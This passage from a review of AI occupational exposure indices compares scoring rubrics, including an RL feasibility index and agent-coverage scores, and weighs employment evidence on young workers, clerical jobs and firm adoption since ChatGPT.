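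There is some evidence that the newer ratings are better. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated E1 or E2, its labels predicted which ones people bring to Claude barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54, while the new ratings reached between 0.64 and 0.67. However, no outside group of people has checked the new labels, and the seven models are small ones rating what larger ones can do. The fitted version also rates 24% of the tasks with recorded Claude use as E0. Mouchel and colleagues answer that people may use AI for a task without halving the time it takes.

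### From helping a person to working alone

The rubrics described so far assume a person is using the model. Agents can now carry out many steps by themselves, so several teams have tried to score what work an agent could take over.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scores each task from 0 to 1 on capability and workflow coverage. Capability is how well current agents perform the task by professional standards, estimated from benchmarks and reports of real deployments. Workflow coverage is how far an agent can finish the task in its normal setting without handing it back to a person. An agent might write claim letters well but score low on coverage if it had to keep asking a colleague whether the customer had telephoned. According to the paper, Eloundou and colleagues implicitly set coverage to 1. This is a fair warning against reading their scores as automation scores, but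 it is less fair as a criticism of their work, which asked only about time saved.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates O\*NET tasks by whether a person could delegate them to an agent, and checks the results against those of a person who had not seen its ratings. It also lists an index built by matching tasks to about 888,000 published "skill" files, which are instructions people write for agents.

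### Which tasks AI could learn

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) instead study what AI could learn to do. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This requires an *environment*, software in which the model can try the task and a grader can score the attempt. Companies now build imitation workplaces for this purpose, with an email inbox, a chat program and a browser. Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimated how feasible it would be to build such an environment for each O\*NET task, and call the result the RL Feasibility Index.

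Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, did the main scoring. It first checked whether each task requires substantial physical work. If so, the task scored zero and was not rated further, because these environments exist only in software. Of the 17,893 scored tasks, 43.9% scored zero at this step.

The model scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions. The table describes both ends of each scale and gives the average score for tasks that passed the gate.

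| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge the result, and they disagree | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Already digital and very cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Critical information is tacit | All the information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Task variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure | 4.4 |
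| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on one another | A single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Rare, late and general | Immediate and specific at every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complex proprietary screens | Plain text, code or interfaces made for programs | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | No product to inspect | A self-contained product that graders can inspect | 6.6 |

If $\bar{S}$ is a task's average over the eight dimensions, its index is

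$$RL = \frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

so a task with all ones scores 0 and a task with all tens scores 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim letter scores 6, 7, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 9. The average is 6.75, and the index is 5.75/9 × 100, or about 64. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by O\*NET's importance ratings. The model sees the occupation's title along with each task, because drafting correspondence is routine for a legal secretary and can be delicate for a chief executive.

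Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Insurance claims and policy processing clerks rank ninth of 894 occupations, with 70. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners, score zero because every one of their tasks failed the gate.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) provides the theory behind the emphasis on verification. In its model, work on a task generates data, the data improves the algorithm, and the better algorithm does more of the task, which generates more data. According to Tomei and Klein Teeselink's summary, a task feeds this loop well if people can verify the result and rewards come often. In the model, even when the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly in the long run, as a power of time.

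Averaging the eight dimensions is the weakest step in building the index. Tomei and Klein Teeselink call simulability a prerequisite and say training is impractical without it. But a task that scores 1 on simulability and 10 on everything else would get an index of 87.5, well above the average for data entry keyers. A low score on a prerequisite ought to cap the total. Such lopsided tasks must be rare, because the dimensions mostly rise and fall together. One underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight scores, and only tool access varies largely on its own.

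Across all occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with Eloundou and colleagues' beta. Most of this agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation drops to 0.38, and the correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings is slightly negative.

The two indices differ most over two kinds of job. Power plant operators, gas plant operators and railroad conductors score low on beta and high on RL feasibility. They produce little text, but they watch instruments, choose from a limited set of actions and soon find out whether they chose well. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists score high on beta and low on RL feasibility. A language model can speed up much of an executive's paperwork, but there is no agreed way to grade a strategy and no easy way to simulate a company. Microbiologists score low on RL feasibility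 because their laboratory work fails the gate.

It is hard to tell whether the power plant result is a real finding or an artifact. A simulator can score a control decision instantly, but utilities and regulators are unlikely to let a half-trained agent run a plant, and the index leaves out legal limits and the consequences of errors. Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe the index as a guide to where pressure may build up and do not forecast employment.

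### Different models, different scores

Scores from a language model may depend on which model does the rating. Eloundou and colleagues found early signs of this. GPT-4 and the human raters put 66% of tasks in the same class, and GPT-4 agreed with itself on only 76% when the researchers slightly changed the rubric's wording. People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each gave E1 to about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning that many E1 labels at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 E1 labels was only 0.22.

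Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave Eloundou and colleagues' rubric and the same O\*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on 57% to 73% of the labels. Average exposure was 0.14 in one model's ratings and 0.51 in another's. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10% exposed in the original GPT-4 ratings, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude's.

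Some of the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be legitimate, since a newer model's ratings may reflect more capable AI. That can't explain much of the gap between GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, which all came out in 2025. When Yin and colleagues estimated AI's effect on employment by county, changing only which model's scores they used changed the estimate from a statistically significant loss to a small gain that could have been chance.

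In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin suggests that the models may disagree because nobody has settled what "exposure" means, in which case better prompts won't fix the problem. She wants researchers to publish the range across models instead of one number. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes the team's more basic objection, that the approach is "circular" because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring.

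Tomei and Klein Teeselink know of these results, and repeated their own scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The occupation scores from the three models correlate at about 0.97. Much of the apparent conflict with Yin and colleagues comes from what the two teams measured. A correlation ignores levels, so it would be perfect even if one model gave every occupation half the score that another gave. Averaging over an occupation's tasks also cancels many disagreements about single tasks, and the task-level correlations are lower, between 0.87 and 0.90.

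The physical gate raises the figure too. Models easily distinguish stonemasonry from bookkeeping, and their gate decisions match for about 94% to 95% of tasks. If two models made identical gate decisions but their scores for the remaining tasks were completely unrelated, the published averages and spread imply that their task scores would still correlate at about 0.8, because both would give so many tasks a zero. Most of the agreement is therefore about which work is physical, and a smaller part is about which office work is easier to learn.

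Even so, the RL index looks steadier. Its average across occupations ranges only from 29.0 to 33.1 depending on the model, whereas Yin and colleagues found a gap of more than threefold. The form of the question may be one reason. Under a 50% threshold, two models that expect savings of 45% and 55% give opposite labels, but on a ten-point scale they would differ by about a point. This steadiness doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because the three models probably learned from much the same text and could share the same mistaken picture of what a railroad conductor does.

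### Exposure to AI, or just office work

An index that measured only how much of a job is thinking rather than lifting would agree well with most exposure indices. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested this on 773 occupations, using Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 scores and the AIOE measure of Felten and colleagues, which links AI applications to human abilities. The GPT-4 scores correlate at 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.83 with an index of manual ability. For AIOE, the correlations are 0.85 and −0.91. The two measures correlate with each other at 0.86. The AI applications that go into AIOE hardly differ in their effect on its scores, since a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among the applications.

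Higher scores for cognitive work are reasonable in a description of which jobs AI reaches, because language models help with cognitive work and not with bricklaying. They are a problem for estimating what AI has done to employment or pay, because anything else that affected office jobs in the same years, such as higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom, would look like an effect of AI. Rai also finds that better-paid occupations score higher on both measures, but that this relationship reverses among occupations with similar cognitive content.

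Webb's patent measure is the exception. Its correlations with the other two scores are near zero, and it is only weakly related to cognitive content. This difference doesn't make it accurate, and Rai notes that nobody has tested whether it measures exposure to AI either.

*Your Job at Risk?* (2026), a Princeton thesis, compares eight recent indices and finds that some have little or no correlation with any of the others. It then models what the indices have in common and finds that Eloundou and colleagues' beta tracks this common factor most reliably. That is a reason to prefer beta if the common factor is exposure to AI, but Rai's results suggest that much of the factor may be cognitive content.

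### Why the ranking of jobs reversed

Frey and Osborne's index tends to rate low-paid occupations as more exposed, and two later indices reverse that pattern. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, reports that the correlation between an occupation's wage and its score is −0.56 for Frey and Osborne, +0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues, and +0.54 for AIOE.

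The reversal is partly due to raters considering different kinds of machines. Frey and Osborne's workshop considered any computer-controlled equipment, including robots and self-driving vehicles, so it rated factory, transport and construction workers at high risk. Rubrics for language models exclude robots, and the same workers rank at the bottom. Eloundou and colleagues find that their scores fall slightly as Frey and Osborne's rise, with other measures held constant, and attribute this to physical work. A stonemason's score of zero on the RL index is therefore not evidence that robots can't lay stone.

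Software also got better at originality and persuasion, two bottlenecks that Frey and Osborne expected to protect a job. Ten years later, human raters judged that AI could halve the time for a large majority of the tasks of writers and public relations specialists. They put 69% of the tasks of poets and other creative writers in E1, the category that needs no extra software. The ILO concludes that experts in 2013 underestimated what generative AI would be able to do.

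The question also changed. The Oxford workshop asked whether machines could do *all* of a job's tasks, whereas Eloundou and colleagues measured the share of a job's tasks on which AI would save a person time. A lawyer who can use AI to do half of the job's tasks twice as fast, but still has to appear in court, is safe by the 2013 test and highly exposed by the 2023 one. Both results can be true, and some of the reversal would have happened even if both teams had assumed the same machine capabilities.

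The RL index is a partial check on this, because it is about AI doing a task alone and so is closer to the 2013 question. Its link with pay is much weaker. The average score rises from 34 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 43 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 in the top tenth. Once Tomei and Klein Teeselink allow for seniority, they find no clear relationship with salary. Executives score lowest of any seniority level.

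Clerical work has ranked near the top for exposure whether raters were considering rule-following software, chatbots or agents in training. Frey and Osborne gave office and administrative support the highest risk of any major group, according to the ILO. In 2023, GPT-4 rated correspondence clerks, who write claim letters, 95% exposed. On the RL index, office and administrative support ranks second, behind computer and mathematical occupations.

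## Employment data and the indices' predictive record

Clerical work has ranked near the top of almost every exposure index, and employment in it has grown slowly. In the United States, office, administrative and sales jobs grew by about 1% between 2013 and 2018, according to Coelli and Borland, while other kinds of work grew by 11% or 12%. Whether that counts as a success for the indices depends on what they predicted and whether a simpler method would have predicted it too.

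Since exposure scores don't forecast how many jobs there will be, a job with a high score can grow for a decade without proving the score wrong. It might have grown faster without the technology. The claim one can test is about relative change: occupations with high scores should grow more slowly than occupations with low ones. Economists usually test it with an equation like

$$g_o = a + b\,s_o + c\,x_o + e_o$$

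where $g_o$ is the percentage change in employment in occupation $o$, $s_o$ is its exposure score, $x_o$ is anything else they want to hold constant, and $e_o$ is whatever remains unexplained. If $b$ is negative, exposed occupations fell behind. If $b$ stays negative after the researchers add $x_o$, the score carries information that $x_o$ lacks.

This test is lenient, because a score can pass without explaining much of the change in employment. The estimate of $b$ also includes the effect of anything else that affected the same occupations in the same years. A relative gap can't be converted into a number of lost jobs, because some people who would have worked in exposed occupations may have taken jobs in the comparison group and made it grow.

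### Frey and Osborne's probabilities after five years

Coelli and Borland matched Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to official employment counts for 701 US occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. On their own, the probabilities predicted employment growth between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 6% in an occupation with a probability of 1 and by about 13% in one with a probability of 0, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The "high risk" label, which applies to probabilities above 0.7, was a weaker predictor. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7%, which was 3.5 percentage points less than in the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

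Then Coelli and Borland added the older classification of jobs as routine or nonroutine, manual or cognitive. The gap in job growth between jobs with a probability of 1 and jobs with a probability of 0 shrank to 2.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The categories alone explained 8.2% of the variation in job growth, and adding the probabilities raised this to 8.4%. Over the longer period 2010–18, the estimated effect of the probability turned slightly positive once the categories were included.

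The overlap between the two methods explains most of this. Frey and Osborne put 81% of employment in routine cognitive work at high risk, against 12% in nonroutine cognitive work. Their probabilities and the theory that Autor and colleagues had published ten years earlier both predicted slow growth for office jobs. At least one prominent departure from that theory predicted employment poorly. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high risk although their work is nonroutine, but employment in the occupation nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

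The same data give some support to the perception and manipulation bottleneck, which the probabilities did not reflect. Occupations in the bottom third for perception and manipulation grew about 6 points less than those in the middle third, a difference in the direction Frey and Osborne's theory implies. Occupations in the top third also grew slightly less than those in the middle, though that difference may be due to chance, so job growth did not rise steadily with dexterity.

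Coelli and Borland showed that the probabilities were redundant over these five years, but they couldn't tell whether the workshop had been right about what machines would eventually do. Five years is at most half of "a decade or two", and even the better method left more than nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

### An old decline or a new one

Slow growth in clerical work is weak evidence about AI because it began long before machine learning was useful in offices. To test whether decline had sped up, Michael Handel, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022, took the occupations that widely cited works on automation name as examples of jobs at risk and compared their growth in 1999–2009 with their growth in 2008–18 and with official projections to 2029. Office software, online shopping and self-service machines were already removing jobs in the earlier decade, so if robots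 and machine learning had a new effect, decline should have been faster afterwards.

Handel found little sign of a general acceleration or a break with the earlier trend. The figures for the two decades come from slightly different official series covering different ranges of industries, but Handel thinks the growth rates are comparable enough for this purpose.

Part of the explanation is that people choose examples carelessly. The three million American drivers whom writers on self-driving trucks sometimes cite as at risk include drivers who also sell and deliver goods. Only 1.7 million people drive heavy trucks and tractor-trailers, and some of them drive cement mixers, which rarely do the long highway routes that suit self-driving vehicles best. Handel also points out that automation can enlarge the market for a product. A warehouse that needs fewer people for each order can end up employing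 more people in total if cheaper delivery brings in enough orders.

Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, uses employment data for 2010 to 2023 to compare Frey and Osborne's study with the official projections. The projections, which had forecast gradual change, fit the data much better. This is a fair criticism of the 47% figure as a forecast, though Frey and Osborne meant it as an estimate of technical potential. The data also end too early to show much about the effects of chatbots.

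In 16 European countries, occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment over the 2010s, before ChatGPT, according to Economic Policy's *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*, which covers a study by Stefania Albanesi and four co-authors. This was especially true of occupations with relatively many young and skilled workers. The American evidence since 2022 points the other way for this group.

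### How the starting year changes the answer

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with a newer score based on what people do with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Copilot scores were available only for the 40 highest-scoring and 40 lowest-scoring occupations, and they could match 70 of these 80 to a Frey and Osborne probability. They then followed employment from 2019 to 2024.

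On average, occupations at high risk in Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores lost 3% of their jobs and those at medium risk lost 6%, while those at low risk gained 8%. The scores look roughly successful, though the size of the gaps depends on a few unusual occupations. These are simple averages across occupations, so fashion models, whose number rose by 131%, count for as much as customer service representatives. Without fashion models, the high-risk average would be a loss of about 6%. Without prosthodontists, who make and fit false teeth and whose number rose by 55%, the low-risk gain would drop to about 5%. Low-risk occupations would still gain jobs on average, and the other two groups would still lose them.

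Employment in the occupations with the highest Copilot exposure scores grew by 4% between 2019 and 2024, while employment in those with the lowest scores fell by about 1%. Broady and colleagues infer that generative AI may have made the most exposed workers more productive without replacing many of them in the short run.

The starting year accounts for much of that. In 2020 the pandemic cut employment by 9.5% in the least exposed occupations, which are mostly manual, and by 4.2% in the most exposed ones. From 2022, the last year before chatbots were in wide use, to 2024, employment grew by about 6% in the least exposed occupations and about 2% in the most exposed. In 2024 alone, it fell slightly in the most exposed group and grew by 2.4% in the least exposed. The same table therefore supports either conclusion, depending on whether the comparison starts before or after the pandemic. Two years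 of data on 73 occupations, all chosen because they are at the extremes of exposure, are limited evidence for either one.

### Who ends up claiming unemployment benefit

Employment counts can miss people who lose their jobs, because an employer may dismiss some workers and hire others with different skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used records of who was receiving unemployment benefit in each US state, month by month, from 2010 to 2020. They defined an occupation's unemployment risk as

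$$\text{risk} = \frac{U}{U + E}$$

where $U$ is the number of people from that occupation receiving benefit in a given state and month, and $E$ is the number employed in it. Risk and employment turned out to be only loosely related. In Nebraska, unemployment risk for computer and mathematical workers rose along with their share of employment.

Each exposure score predicted unemployment risk poorly by itself. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1% of the variation in risk across occupations, states and months, and Arntz and colleagues' version, which did best, explained 10.7%. Frank and colleagues then combined a dozen scores in a regression that gives each one a weight and can drop the useless ones. The combination explained 29.8%. They also built a baseline from education, required skills, state, year and season, which explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%.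 They interpret the 18-point improvement as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

That interpretation is doubtful. The benefit records sort people into only about two dozen broad occupation groups, and each group's exposure score is more or less fixed. A model that can freely combine a dozen such scores can largely distinguish the groups from one another, so it may simply have learned that construction workers claim benefits more often than teachers. Testing it on held-out data doesn't solve this problem if it has already seen the same occupation group in other states and months.

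Some of the weights also have the wrong sign. In the full model, higher scores for robots and computer use went with more unemployment, but a higher Frey and Osborne probability went with less, as did higher exposure to language models, though only slightly. Overlap between the scores makes the weights hard to interpret, but these results still make it harder to read the scores as risk ratings. The records end in 2020, before the language model score came out, so that score could not have forecast the unemployment in them.

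Frank and colleagues show that no single score works everywhere. Webb's patent scores predicted unemployment risk best in California, perhaps because of the technology industry there. An older measure of computer use became a better predictor until 2016 and a worse one afterwards. By 2020, higher computer use was associated with lower risk, possibly because people who worked on computers could work from home. A state that used one index to allocate retraining money could be relying on a relationship that had changed sign within the decade.

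Researchers have since begun to study the chatbot period using unemployment benefit records. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) links claims to scores for potential exposure and for observed exposure, which counts a task only where usage records show people using AI for it. Benefit records mostly miss graduates who cannot find a job, because they usually have not worked long enough to claim, yet the clearest change since 2022 has been in hiring.

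### Young workers since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (November 2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million Americans. They estimated the gap with a model that compared more and less exposed young workers in the same firm in the same month, so a firm cutting jobs across the board could not produce it.

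In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have data up to June 2026 and a different headline, 19%. They rank occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 scores and split them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would now be larger than it is by a margin of

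$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

that is, it stands 19% below that path. On the same measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened by about four points in eleven months. It would be a mistake to say that it grew from 16% to 19%, because those figures come from different calculations.

The revision also weakens the earlier figure. Job titles were missing for roughly 30% of the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in many of them and improved how they match ADP's occupations to the exposure scores. After these changes, the simple comparison is much the same, but the within-firm estimates are more sensitive to the model's specification. Those estimates still point in the same direction, though their precision varies across samples.

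The gap is confined to young workers. Across all ages, employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths, it rose by about 10%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they see no economy-wide displacement.

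The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. Hiring has fallen across all ages since 2022, and the hiring rate for young workers fell further in exposed jobs than in others. Young workers also became less likely to quit or lose their jobs, and that drop was no smaller in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. If AI is responsible, it has mostly kept young people from being hired rather than pushed them out of jobs they already had. Changes in base pay have barely varied with exposure, although ADP's figure leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations.

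### Interest rates, the pandemic, remote work and degrees

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, eight months after American interest rates began to rise and while technology firms were recovering from a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these rival explanations by adding controls to an equation like the one above. Their baseline compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms present in the data since 2018. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth.

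| Control added | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work, from job postings | −15.2 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work (job postings) and degrees together | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier rate changes and mostly reflects industries that make or build things, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 rises on office work. Stronger evidence against interest rates is that the gap kept widening long after they peaked. Removing computer occupations from the data also leaves the estimate almost unchanged, so a slump in technology hiring can't fully explain the gap.

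Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much in-person work, and their relative position rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the pandemic gain by November 2022, but the decline continued for another three and a half years, so it was more than a return to normal. Still, exposed and unexposed jobs had been moving differently before any chatbot existed, which makes it harder to attribute the later gap to one product.

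Researchers disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and falling junior employment is explained by remote work, which may make it harder for young people to find jobs. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler found that the link weakens considerably after controlling for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job postings. The two teams also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role.

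Of the controls, only education makes much difference. It halves the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. In a second sample, of firms present since 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which could be chance. How much this weakens the case that AI caused the gap depends on why degrees and exposure go together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that language models are best at the written knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for degrees may remove part of the effect they want to measure. If the pandemic instead damaged students' learning or graduates' job market for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller estimate is the better one.

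The data can't easily separate the effect of AI exposure from graduates' troubles, because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth. That leaves no graduate jobs with very low exposure to compare. Rai's finding that exposure scores mostly track how cognitive a job is, whatever the AI involved, reflects the same problem. The education explanation has less force in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Among these, the most exposed lost young workers and the least exposed gained them, with a similar split up to age 30. This seems the strongest evidence that graduates' troubles don't explain the whole employment gap.

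The same evidence helps answer another objection, that a general hiring freeze could explain the gap without AI. A freeze without layoffs hurts people about to start work. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a freeze would create a gap in that age group. But the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and, less consistently, among 18- to 21-year-olds.

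### Do other data show the same gap?

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the main results use only firms that stayed in the data throughout. The gap is much smaller in national survey data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 2.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll sample. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a short companion piece by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it reflects revisions to the survey's population weights. Because the rest is unexplained, the 19% figure is best read as describing firms like those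 in the sample.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. They used data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The result was the same when they included people who want a job but aren't looking for one. They also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work was more available.

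This conflicts with the payroll evidence less than it appears to. A graduate who would once have become a junior analyst but now manages a shop does not count as unemployed. In the payroll sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses in more exposed ones. Young people may have lost a particular kind of first job, which an unemployment rate would not measure.

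Most studies of whole economies find no broad disruption. Yale's Budget Lab concluded in October 2025 that the broader American labor market had seen no "discernible disruption" in the 33 months since ChatGPT came out, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Branded a 'Corporate Fiction' by Oxford Economics*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the aggregate. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also reports no broad upheaval, but it finds a gap between occupations. From November 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to automation by generative AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. This pattern is consistent with exposure slowing hiring in an economy that is adding jobs, but the raw comparison is subject to the confounding described above.

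Danish records allow a different test, because the government asks firms whether they use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier employment path. Adopters fell further behind their own path than non-adopters did, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and almost entirely from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. It was 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others, so the exposure scores did identify where in the firm employment changed most. Wages did not respond.

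Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't gives better evidence than comparing occupations, since a rise in interest rates would affect both groups of firms. The evidence isn't conclusive, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that already expected to need fewer people may have been quicker to try it. The effect of adoption is also too small to see in national figures. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the employment decline in Denmark's exposed industries to adoption.

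*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, scored 321 occupations by recorded use of Anthropic's Claude and followed them from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, and employment showed no detectable effect. The losses fell mainly on the lowest paid, with service workers down 24.3%. A chatbot seems unlikely to have caused so large a loss among service workers, few of whom do much of their work on a computer, and other changes in low-wage pay after the pandemic may account for part of it. By contrast, the payroll and Danish studies, which follow individual workers or firms month by month, both find that employment changed and pay did not.

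All these studies cover a short period. The payroll data end only 43 months after ChatGPT's release, and Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough people used AI at work for an effect to be visible. The link Autor and colleagues found between computers and changing tasks was also weak at first. A finding of no effect up to 2024 is therefore poor evidence about 2030, and a gap that appeared within three years may reflect a temporary adjustment.

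### Which score, and which kind of use

The payroll result changed little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, including suitability for machine learning, Felten and colleagues' AIOE and a Copilot-based measure. With each score, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%. Most of these scores are high for the same office jobs, so their agreement is closer to a single confirmation than to five independent ones. The analysis did not include Webb's patent measure, which Rai found to be nearly unrelated to the others.

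Other tests are far less stable. Yin and colleagues' estimate for county employment changed sign depending on which language model did the scoring. County estimates depend on detecting a small effect across all workers, whereas the payroll team looks at the one age group in which the change is large and compares whole fifths of the occupational ranking. Small disagreements about single jobs matter less in the payroll comparison.

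How people use AI predicts employment better than how much they use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use, along with total use, in one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, only handing over tasks was clearly linked to lower employment, with growth about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in that kind of use. The link weakened steadily with age. Among workers over 40, collaborative use was linked to slightly higher employment, about 2% per standard deviation.

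If this holds up, it is a weakness of scores such as Eloundou and colleagues', which would mark an occupation as exposed whether employment among its young workers was falling or rising. But the evidence comes from use of one company's product, classified by that company's model, and the users who hand work over to it may be concentrated in occupations that were shrinking anyway.

### The tests side by side

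The table gives the scores each study tested, the period, the outcome and the result. "Beta" is Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 score.

| Study | Index | Place and period | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | Frey and Osborne | US, 2013–18 | Employment in 701 occupations | About 6.6 points less growth at probability 1 than at 0; nothing significant after sorting jobs by routineness |
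| Handel, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics | None; occupations cited as at risk | US, 1999–2018 | Employment growth | Little sign of faster decline |
| Handel | Frey and Osborne | US, 2010–23 | Employment | Gradual change, as official projections expected |
| Economic Policy | AI exposure | 16 European countries, 2010s | Share of employment | Exposed occupations gained |
| Frank and colleagues | A dozen scores | US states, 2010–20 | Receipt of unemployment benefit | Best single score explains 10.7% of variation; all together add 18 points to a baseline |
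| Broady and colleagues | Frey and Osborne | US, 2019–24 | Employment in 70 occupations | High risk −3%, medium −6%, low +8% |
| Broady and colleagues | Copilot use | US, 2019–24 | Employment in 73 occupations | Most exposed +4%, least exposed −1%; order reverses from 2022 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Beta | US payrolls, November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment, ages 22–25 | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs; about half the gap remains after allowing for degrees |
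| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Beta | US national survey, 2022–24 | Employment, youngest workers | 2.2-point gap, possibly zero |
| Fairlie and Wu | AI exposure and remote work | US, summer 2026 | Unemployment of recent graduates | No significant rise; some link with remote work |
| Department of Employment and Workplace Relations | Exposure to automation by generative AI | Australia, November 2022 to February 2026 | Employment | Most exposed fifth +5.6%, least exposed +9.5% |
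| Bonin and colleagues | AI adoption by firms, with occupational exposure | Denmark, 2023 to late 2025 | Employment in adopting firms | 11% below trend relative to other firms; 25% in exposed occupations |
| Edlich and Slok | Recorded use of Claude | US, 2015–25 | Real wages and employment | Wage growth 6.7% lower; no employment effect |

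## Controlled tests of what makes AI agents fail

Evaluators can directly study why AI manages one task and fails at another, which employment records can't explain. They can give the same agent hundreds of tasks, run each one several times and look for what the failures have in common. The task property they have studied most is length.

### Length as a measure of difficulty

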